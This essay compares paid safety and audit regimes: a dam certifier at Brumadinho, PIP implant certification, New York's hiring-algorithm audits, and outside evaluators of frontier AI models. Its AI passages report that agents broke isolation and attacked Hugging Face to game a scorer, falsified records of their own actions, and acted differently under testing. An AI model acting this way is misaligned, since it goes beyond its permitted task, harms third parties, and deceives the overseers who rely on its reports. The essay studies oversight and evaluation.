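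A model may misbehave too rarely for a small back-check to be useful. Suppose a model sabotages one task in 1,000, and two honest assessors each give it 1,000 tasks. Each has a 37% chance of seeing no sabotage, and there is a 46% chance that only one of them sees it. A regulator that punished such disagreements would often punish an honest assessor. With 5,000 tasks each, the chance of disagreement falls to about 1%, but the check costs five times as much.

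A model may also behave better when it can detect that it is being tested, just as a plant can run its filters harder on the day of an audit. The Gujarat colleges dealt with this by arriving unannounced. Assessors of AI would need a similar way to observe the model in ordinary use.

Accurate readings reduced pollution in Gujarat because there was a legal limit to compare them with and a regulator that could shut down the worst offenders. If nobody has set a limit for a dangerous capability, an assessor can report every test result for an AI model accurately and still call the model safe enough to release. Even an unfavourable verdict may change little unless somebody has the power to delay the release.

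## Safety certifiers paid by the manufacturer: the Brumadinho dam and PIP breast implants

Gujarat's auditors reported measurements, whereas a safety certifier states that a structure or product is safe enough to use. The owner or manufacturer usually chooses and pays the certifier. Two failures are well documented. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German company, declared a mining dam near Brumadinho stable a few months before it collapsed. TÜV Rheinland, a separate German company, approved the quality system of a French manufacturer that was filling breast implants with unapproved silicone.

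### The dam at Brumadinho

Iron ore mines produce wet, sandy waste called tailings, which mining companies often store behind dams. Dam I, at the Córrego do Feijão mine of the Brazilian company Vale, itself consisted largely of tailings. A dam like this can liquefy, meaning that loose, wet material that has held firm for years suddenly loses most of its strength and flows.

Dam I collapsed suddenly just before half past twelve on 25 January 2019, sending mud rapidly downstream (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure*, 2019). The collapse killed 270 people. The victims' families count 272 because two of the women who died were pregnant (Estado de Minas, *Ex-presidente da Vale volta a ser réu em ações pelo desastre*, 2026).

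Brazilian rules required an outside firm to declare at regular intervals whether such a dam was stable, and Vale chose and paid the firm. Engineers measure stability by the factor of safety:

F = strength resisting a slide / load driving it

A slope fails when its factor of safety falls to 1. According to World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019), TÜV SÜD's audit calculated a factor of 1.09 for the undrained case, in which water trapped in the tailings cannot escape fast enough and weakens them. Engineers commonly want at least 1.3 for this case.

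The difference is larger than it looks, because nobody knows a dam's strength exactly. If the estimate of strength has a standard error of 10%, a calculated safety factor of 1.09 leaves about a 20% chance that the true factor is below 1, compared with about 1% for a calculated factor of 1.3.

The error in this case may have been even larger. World Mine Tailings Failures notes that the calculation depended on unreliable readings of water pressure, and that none of the instruments for detecting movement inside the dam had been installed correctly. The auditors also lacked the earthquake and foundation studies they needed to identify what might trigger liquefaction. Their analysis did indicate that the whole dam would fail at once if it liquefied.

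### What the certifier knew

Investigators seized TÜV SÜD's documents and internal emails after the collapse. Hill (2019) reports in *Brazil dam* that these records showed employees had known about a liquefaction problem for around a year, and that the firm's analyses had fallen short of the official level required to certify the dam. The central accusation is that the employees then switched to new and faulty calculation methods so that they could declare the dam safe (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*).

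TÜV SÜD has consistently denied wrongdoing and maintains that its declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time. In a 2019 statement, the company said that the declaration described the dam's condition when the document was sent to Vale, and that a very comprehensive report accompanied it.

Insurance Journal reported that the report showed cracks in the drainage channels and recommended a new system to detect tiny movements in the soil, but also said that the dam met the minimum legal requirements for stability. An engineer could have seen reasons to worry in the full report, but an official or mine worker who relied on the declaration learned only that the dam had passed.

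### The consultant that would not sign

Brazilian authorities say that Vale had also hired the local division of Tractebel, a subsidiary of the French energy group Engie, to certify the dam in September 2018. Public Eye's *When commodity traders get caught* reports that Tractebel's inspectors refused. Vale then went back to TÜV SÜD, which had signed a more detailed audit in June, and TÜV SÜD certified the dam.

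According to Insurance Journal, prosecutors accused Vale of replacing outside auditors who refused to make false declarations and of pressuring inspectors, as a "recurrent practice", to approve reviews.

If the prosecutors are right, this assessor shopping was more harmful than the kind that distorted credit ratings. A rating agency can give an honest but unusually favourable rating without knowing that others were stricter, but a certifier that sees a client dismiss a stricter rival learns that it would lose the work if it refused to sign. The certifier may also tell itself that refusing would make nobody safer, since the client would find someone else to sign. Tractebel lost the work when it refused, and the mine stayed open. If the law had required Tractebel to send its refusal directly to the mining regulator, Vale could not have replaced the firm so quietly.

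The favourable verdict may also have made exposure less likely, by helping to delay an investigation that could have shown it was false. A state prosecutor told the Brazilian news site G1 that his office had demanded safety documents about the dam in June 2018. Euronews (2019) reported that Vale's lawyers replied in November without supplying them, and cited TÜV SÜD's positive reviews. Vale said it had asked the prosecutor to drop the inquiry because it "fully trusted" those reports. In the honesty condition, the chance of exposure is usually treated as independent of the verdict, but in this case it may not have been.

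### What the courts have decided

Nearly eight years after the Brumadinho dam collapsed, the main cases about TÜV SÜD's responsibility are still open. Brasil de Fato reports that Brazil's Superior Court of Justice has upheld a fine of 86 million reais on Vale for withholding information about the dam's stability, but that ruling does not concern TÜV SÜD's conduct.

The Brazilian criminal trial of Vale and TÜV SÜD employees began in February 2026. In June the Superior Court rejected attempts by engineers from both companies to end the cases against them (Correio da Manhã, 2026). Three of the four defendants who had appealed were TÜV SÜD engineers (Costa, *Brumadinho*, 2026). The court also reopened the case against Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, which a lower court had dismissed in 2024 for lack of evidence (Agência Brasil, *Former Vale head faces retrial over Brumadinho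 tragedy*, 2026). These decisions mean only that there is enough evidence for the cases to continue.

The cause of the collapse is also in dispute. Robertson and colleagues, whom Vale's lawyers had hired, attributed it to slow deformation inside the dam combined with a loss of strength after heavy rain. According to Brasil de Fato, a confidential Federal Police report instead gave a decisive role to a procedure that Vale and TÜV SÜD had set and that conflicted with international technical rules. One defendant argued that a police report had revealed facts that were missing from the indictment and could break the link between his conduct and the deaths. The Superior Court unanimously rejected his appeal, according to MPF's *Informativo 5/2026* (2026), a bulletin from Brazil's federal prosecutors.

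In Munich, about 1,500 survivors and relatives are suing TÜV SÜD for roughly €600 million. They argue that if the firm had refused to declare the dam stable, communities would have been evacuated and workers would have stayed out of the mine, according to Antenne Bayern's *Münchner Prozess um Dammbruch mit 270 Toten geht weiter*. The court, which resumed hearings in December 2026, is considering whether the German parent company is responsible for what happened in Brazil, and in particular what a German engineer knew about the dam. The technical reports the court had commissioned had still not arrived in the last week of November, according to KNA's *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter* (2026).

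Munich prosecutors have been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager for negligent homicide since 2019 but have not decided whether to bring charges. ECCHR, a human rights group that supports the victims, warns in its statement *Brumadinho-Dammbruch* that the time limit for prosecution expires in January 2029.

Delay and company structure both reduce L, the certifier's loss on exposure. Suppose that, when the certifier signed, the dam had a 5% chance of collapsing and a court had a 50% chance of eventually ordering the certifier's parent company to pay €600 million. The expected loss would be €15 million, or about €9 million if payment came ten years later and the certifier discounted it at 5% a year. If only the Brazilian subsidiary were liable, the loss could not exceed what the subsidiary owned.

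Even €9 million is probably far more than TÜV SÜD could earn by certifying one dam, so signing looks like a bad decision for the group. The people who signed may have cared more about keeping Vale as a local client than about a remote loss to the group, much as Andersen's Houston partners depended on Enron. Or they may have persuaded themselves that the dam would not fall soon because it had stood for decades.

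### How PIP deceived its certifier

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. Breast implants are in the European Union's highest risk class for medical devices, so a manufacturer needs approval from a notified body, a certifier that a national government has authorised to check products against EU law. Notified bodies are usually private companies. The manufacturer chooses and pays one, and PIP chose TÜV Rheinland.

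TÜV Rheinland examined PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for buying materials, making implants and checking the results. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) records that TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. TÜV Rheinland did not inspect PIP's business records or have the implants tested. In 2010 French authorities established that PIP had been using cheaper industrial silicone instead of the approved gel.

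An announced visit gives a dishonest manufacturer time to hide unapproved material and prepare paperwork that looks correct. If the production records name the approved gel for every batch, they will match the written procedures, and a certifier that compares the two won't discover that the factory is using a different gel, however carefully it reads them.

A false story is harder to reconcile with purchase records, because they have to match the quantity of goods sold. A factory that makes 100,000 implants a year, with 300 grams of gel in each, needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show only 10 tonnes of the approved kind, the other 20 tonnes must have come from somewhere else. A laboratory could also test implants bought from a hospital, as Stiftung Warentest began buying its test items from shops.

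### What a certifier owes the user

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had received PIP implants, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that its inspectors would have discovered the fraud if they had looked at delivery notes and invoices. A German appeal court rejected her claim. According to Bristows' *Case analysis*, the court held that the certifier's role was not to protect patients, and that regular announced inspections were enough when nothing had aroused suspicion.

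The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed about the purpose of certification. It confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect end users, but left national courts to decide whether this made them directly liable to patients (Palmer and Campbell, *Defective medical devices*, 2017). The court also ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might not comply with the rules, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.

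This compromise has some merit. PIP set out to deceive its certifier, and a certifier that had to search every client for fraud would charge much more, including to honest manufacturers. But a duty that begins only when there is evidence of a problem gives the certifier a reason not to look for evidence. A certifier that never tests an implant avoids having to investigate a strange result, annoy its client and risk a lawsuit if it handles the matter badly.

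Whether a certifier was liable for missing the same fraud could depend on where the patient sued. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's case later in 2017 because TÜV Rheinland had no grounds for suspicion. In France, after years of conflicting decisions, the Paris Court of Appeal held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

The EU also changed what certifiers had to do. A 2013 European Commission Recommendation, reproduced by Lexaris, observed that certifiers, known as notified bodies, interpreted the rules differently, and advised them to add unannounced audits to their ordinary assessments. The 2017 medical device regulation made these audits compulsory at least once every five years and required certifiers to test product samples. A fraud lasting ten years would therefore face at least two unannounced audits. If each independently had a 50% chance of uncovering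 it, two audits would have a combined chance of 75%.

Making these checks compulsory also protects the more careful certifiers. When surprise visits were optional, a certifier that insisted on them risked losing customers to a rival that did not. But manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies, and the EU AI Act relies on similar certifiers for some high-risk systems.

### Independence and scope

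TÜV SÜD already had the calculation that should have made it hesitate before certifying the dam. Surprise visits would have added little, and better instruments would mostly have reinforced that warning. It would have been more useful to make the certifier independent of Vale by having a regulator choose it and preventing Vale from dismissing it.

Making the certifier independent of PIP would have done less to expose the fraud. A certifier appointed and paid by the French government could have read the same false records on the same announced visits and reached the same conclusion in good faith. To catch the fraud, a certifier needed to check the implants and the company's purchases as well as its procedures, and to visit the factory without warning.

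The remedies overlap in practice, because a client that chooses its certifier can favour one that asks for little. PIP had no reason to pay for tests that would expose it, and TÜV Rheinland had little reason to demand them. But if a regulator fixes only the payment arrangements, an honest certifier can still certify a dangerous product, because the certificate covers only what the certifier examined.

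## New York City's audits of hiring algorithms

Many employers use software to rank job applicants, or to reject some before a person reads their applications. This software can treat one sex or race worse than another, and a rejected applicant has no way to tell. New York City's Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in 2021, requires employers to hire outside auditors to test these tools for bias. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial algorithms. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, according to the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The law therefore provides more than three years of evidence on how a compulsory AI audit works, which helps in judging the newer audit mandates for developers of the most advanced models.

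### What the law requires

An employer in the city may not use a covered tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Most employers lease their tools from software vendors, but the law puts these duties on employers because the city has little power over vendors based elsewhere.

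The law covers tools based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the department's narrow reading of that phrase. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

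Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Auditing Work* that an independent auditor is a third party with no financial stake in the hiring tool's success or the employer's finances. A fee for the audit does not count as a stake. The employer chooses and pays the auditor, who does not need a licence.

### How auditors calculate the impact ratio

The main figure in every audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects members of different groups:

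impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 80 of the men and 60 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 30/40, or 0.75, and the men's is 1.

Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

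Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The women's 0.75 would justify a closer look, though it would not prove that the employer had broken the law. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool unless another anti-discrimination law prohibits it.

### Why so few employers posted an audit

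In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

Wright and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as mass disobedience. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, or might use one in a way the law does not cover. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have posted the report where the students did not find it. It might also be breaking the law, through ignorance or because it has an audit and prefers to hide it. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

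Much of the trouble comes from how the law defines a covered tool. An employer that treats a ranking program's score as its most important criterion needs an audit, but one that leases the same software and officially weighs the score equally with a recruiter's opinion does not. Applicants can't see how much weight an employer gives the score. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

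Groves and colleagues analysed the 46 comments that the department received on its final draft of the rules. They found that civil society groups had often asked it to drop the "substantially assist" test, warning that employers could use the test to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep the test, and the department kept it.

The law may still have done some good that the number of audits does not reflect. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but had decided not to use them for jobs in New York. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law had made their clients think about how they used AI. But the exemption limits what even an honest auditor can achieve, because an employer that decides the law does not apply will not hire one.

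### What the impact ratio can miss

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the audits themselves, analyses all 116 its researchers could find up to November 2024. It identifies several ways an audit can follow the rules but reveal little about how an employer treats its applicants.

For tools that give scores, the audit has to compare groups only at the median score, which is often the wrong cutoff to check. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, their scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, and men score 0.2 standard deviations higher on average. About 54% of the men and 46% of the women score above the median, so the women's impact ratio is 0.85. But if the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, about 6% of the men and 4% of the women get an interview, and the ratio is 0.66.

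Applicants often decline to state their race or sex, and auditors leave those applicants out of the calculation. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for at least some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more applicants than it was available for. Suppose a tool advances 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 1, and another 50 applicants are of unknown sex. If all 50 are women and the tool rejects them all, the women's selection rate is 40 out of 150, or 27%, and their impact ratio is 0.67.

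Gerchick and colleagues applied this worst case to the published audits that gave the necessary figures, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the missing applicants are distributed among the groups in the same way as the known ones, the share that could be below 0.8 falls to 28%.

The rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or no data on its own applicants. If there is too little real data, auditors may use "test data" instead. About 16% of the audit reports did so. In one case the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit couldn't show anything about how the tool scores real people.

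A fair tool can also produce a low ratio by chance. Suppose a tool selects 40% of every group on average, and one group has only 50 applicants. About one time in ten, the tool will select 15 or fewer of them, which puts the group's ratio below 0.8. An audit of a fair tool that covers many small groups will therefore often find at least one low ratio. For this reason, the rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but this removes the figures for some of the smallest minorities, particularly Native Americans.

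The required audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity. A tool that rejects every applicant over 50 could have perfect impact ratios.

### The client's control over the audit

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors liked the law's aim but thought the law worked badly, and many complained that its scope was too open to interpretation. They disagreed about whether an independent auditor could advise a client on how to fix its tool, which some thought made the auditor part of the project. Many had audited companies that were already their clients. Two pointed out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is stricter about consulting for audit clients. Some employers had used another department of their own company as the independent auditor.

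Auditors also struggled to get data. Employers hired them, but the vendors often held the records and did not want to release them. Non-disclosure agreements between employer and vendor could also block access. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that somebody acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described clients who shared little data until the first results looked bad, and then shared everything. If clients behave like this, only bad results get a second look, so the final figures will be too favourable even if nobody lies.

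The employer also controls publication. Wright and colleagues write that, according to several auditors, clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fell short of the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below the rule's threshold of 0.8. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios before the study began, though it may have stopped using the tool.

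Employers did publish some bad results. In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a single report can contain dozens of ratios. But nobody knows how many audits employers have kept private.

Hiding a bad audit can be rational for an employer. At $1,500 a day, the fine for a single continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year. Suppose, for illustration, that an employer sees a 2% chance of paying that fine, and that posting a ratio of 0.75 would raise its chance of losing a $1 million discrimination lawsuit by two percentage points. The expected cost is then about $11,000 if it hides the audit and $20,000 if it posts it. Wright and colleagues also suspect that lawyers may advise some clients that withholding an audit is safer.

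Random assignment and fixed fees, as in Gujarat, would have helped partly, because an assigned auditor would have had less reason to accept a convenient selection of data. If the auditor also had to send its report straight to the city, the employer could not have suppressed the report. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place. But the assigned auditor would still have needed the vendor's data, and would have calculated the same ratio from the same incomplete records. Employers that considered themselves exempt would still not have been audited.

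### How the city enforced the law

The department relied mainly on complaints, but job seekers rarely know enough to file one. An applicant would have to know that an employer used a tool, that the tool's score counted enough in the decision for the law to apply, and that no valid audit existed. When *Null Compliance* appeared in 2024, Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. State auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one operator told the caller to complain to the employer. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law and so stands to gain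 from stricter enforcement.

The state auditors also checked the department's own review of 32 companies that had published audits. The department had found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the posting of results. If all 17 were real, the department had caught at most 6% of the violations at these companies. According to DLA Piper, the department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Because all 32 companies had published audits, the comparison gives no estimate of how many others should have published one and did not.

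The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult technical experts and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state auditors had found.

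Soon afterwards, in January 2026, Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists discrimination by AI on the department's new agenda. By November the department had more money, more staff and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), which advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Levine's plan for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, The Chief reported in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The city has also ordered a study of how such tools affect its own employees, including in hiring, under Local Law 25 of 2026, reproduced on the legislation tracker intro.nyc.

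It is less clear how much of this new energy has gone into Local Law 144. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt (2026), two lawyers surveying recent rules on AI in employment, still singled out the Comptroller's findings as the notable development on the law. But a more active department could subpoena employers' records, which neither job seekers nor researchers can do. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner has this power, and the records could show whether recruiters give a tool's score as little weight as the employer says.

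## Outside evaluators of frontier AI: METR, Apollo Research, Epoch AI and government institutes

New York's auditors are paid by employers, who are legally required to hire one. The organisations that test the most advanced AI models mostly work by invitation, and the best known of them, METR, charges developers nothing. METR could still feel pressure to be lenient, because it can study an unreleased model only if the developer grants access, and a developer that dislikes the result need not invite it again.

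### How a developer and an evaluator arrange a test

METR's evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrates the usual steps. According to METR (2026), it agreed with Anthropic to assess, without payment, how well the model could do AI research. Anthropic gave METR access to the model for ten business days, with its reasoning visible. It also supplied the scores of Mythos 5.1 and other models on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee. METR relied mainly on this information and ran only a few tests of its own. It then drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit. After METR approved the final text, Anthropic published it in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model.

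Evaluators have to keep secrets to get this kind of access. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know who the developer is, and they refer to the unreleased model by a codename. Developers have some reason to worry about leaks. METR's *Updates* mentions that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But secrecy also means that if a developer ended an evaluation early, the people who rely on evaluators' findings might never learn that it had begun.

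In October 2026 Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirement, but the operational one is harder for anyone to meet, because an evaluator who works on the company's computers needs its cooperation every day.

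### Who funds the evaluators

METR relies on donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use "significant free tokens", meaning developers let it run their models without charge. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

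The AI Security Institute is a government body funded by taxpayers, so it does not need fees or donors. But it also funds METR, so the two are not fully independent, and agreement between them is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between evaluators with no such tie.

Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress, has received about $48 million since 2022 from its largest donor, the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, according to its *Funders* page. But it also does paid work for the companies whose models it measures, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, and spends any profit on its mission, mainly public research. When choosing partners, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, so it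 gains if the industry prospers, although one test result is unlikely to affect those shares much.

Epoch developed FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, in partnership with OpenAI, whose own models are tested on it. Such relationships matter because a developer that has seen a test's questions can train a model on them, even by accident. Suppose a model can solve 20% of the problems by itself but has memorised the answers to a quarter of them. It will score 100% on that quarter and 20% on the rest, for a total of 40%. Readers who see only the total can't tell that memorisation has doubled the score.

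Readers of a benchmark score need to know who sponsored the test and which problems the developer has seen. Epoch now promises to disclose any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry, although its public list may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. The list includes an audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI in 2026 and an evaluation of a Google DeepMind system on the benchmark. Readers can't tell from disclosure alone how far to discount a score, as the experiments on conflicted advisers showed. A set of problems that no developer has seen would help more, because a model that had memorised answers would do noticeably worse on it than on the problems its developer had seen.

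### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) could exploit flaws in software. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week later. OpenAI then brought in METR and Redwood Research, whose findings informed its own inquiry, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

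In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found during six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted for one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted, or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

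About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, so they looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents also falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though the cases the investigators found were small experiments.

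Investigators who rely on documents from the party they are investigating have to check whether any are missing. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After Wijk and colleagues noted in a draft that the data might be incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a further, overlapping set of 1,196. They then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. From this they estimated that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, but it would be hard to falsify two such large sets of records so that they still matched. PIP's certifier could have made a similar check by comparing the factory's gel purchases with its output.

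The investigation was narrow, however. OpenAI set the dates it covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents and the test, all of which the investigators could answer truthfully without assessing OpenAI's conduct. The agreed scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether its own inquiry was sound, whether its planned remedies were adequate, and how agents later compromised its own systems. Outsiders have to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of why it took a week to notice the attack.

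OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. The private version of the report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

METR took no payment for this work but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. Stan (2026) points out in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that OpenAI thereby supplied the resources for an inquiry into its own agents. The credits gave METR little incentive to favor OpenAI, because METR spent them on the investigation itself and they were worth less than 1% of the $71 million it had just raised.

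How fast the investigators could work depended on OpenAI. They used AI to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, and OpenAI limited how many tokens they could process per minute. It raised the limit from 40 million to 400 million over the three visits. Even if a foundation had paid the bill, only OpenAI could have raised the limit.

The investigators also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse an attack in which about 5% of the agents were instances of the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could make the agents' conduct look better than it was. They caught it making mistakes, and they noticed no lies but could not rule them out. Another company's model would have been a useful check, but OpenAI would have had to let that model read confidential transcripts.

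### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with much more time than it had at OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks. METR again took no payment but accepted free tokens. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

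METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main estimate, based on an index of test scores, was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but stressed that this figure was uncertain.

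Outsiders can examine only some of the evidence behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, since rivals would like to know how a company doubled its pace, but a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason, and readers can't tell from the redacted report which explanation is true.

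METR secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In New York, by contrast, an employer can withhold an entire audit without anyone outside knowing.

METR's access also allowed it to criticise one of Anthropic's public claims. In August, Anthropic had stated in its report on the risks of its models that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a less certain estimate. The central figure was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading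 indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference mattered for judging how close Anthropic was to its own early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed that threshold.

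Making this criticism required information that was not in the public report. But METR published the criticism on 5 November, almost twelve weeks after Anthropic's report, and anyone who relied on the original wording in the meantime had no correction.

### Conclusions that rest on hidden evidence

Buck calls it "evidence-laundering" when a report's conclusion relies on facts that the report does not state, though he does not mean this as a criticism and would prefer a kinder term. The hidden facts may be the developer's secrets, as in METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report. They may also be the assessor's own, which Buck thinks is the case when METR or the UK institute tests a model for dangerous capabilities.

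An assessor can share its secret test tasks with a second evaluator, who can repeat the test on the same model. But only the developer can release its internal records, so anyone rechecking METR's November assessment would need Anthropic's permission.

Buck counts Apollo Research's tests for scheming (covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with the user's or developer's) among the evaluations that hide neither. He also includes the US government's evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the government could test them without an invitation, just as Stiftung Warentest can buy a product from a shop without the manufacturer's permission.

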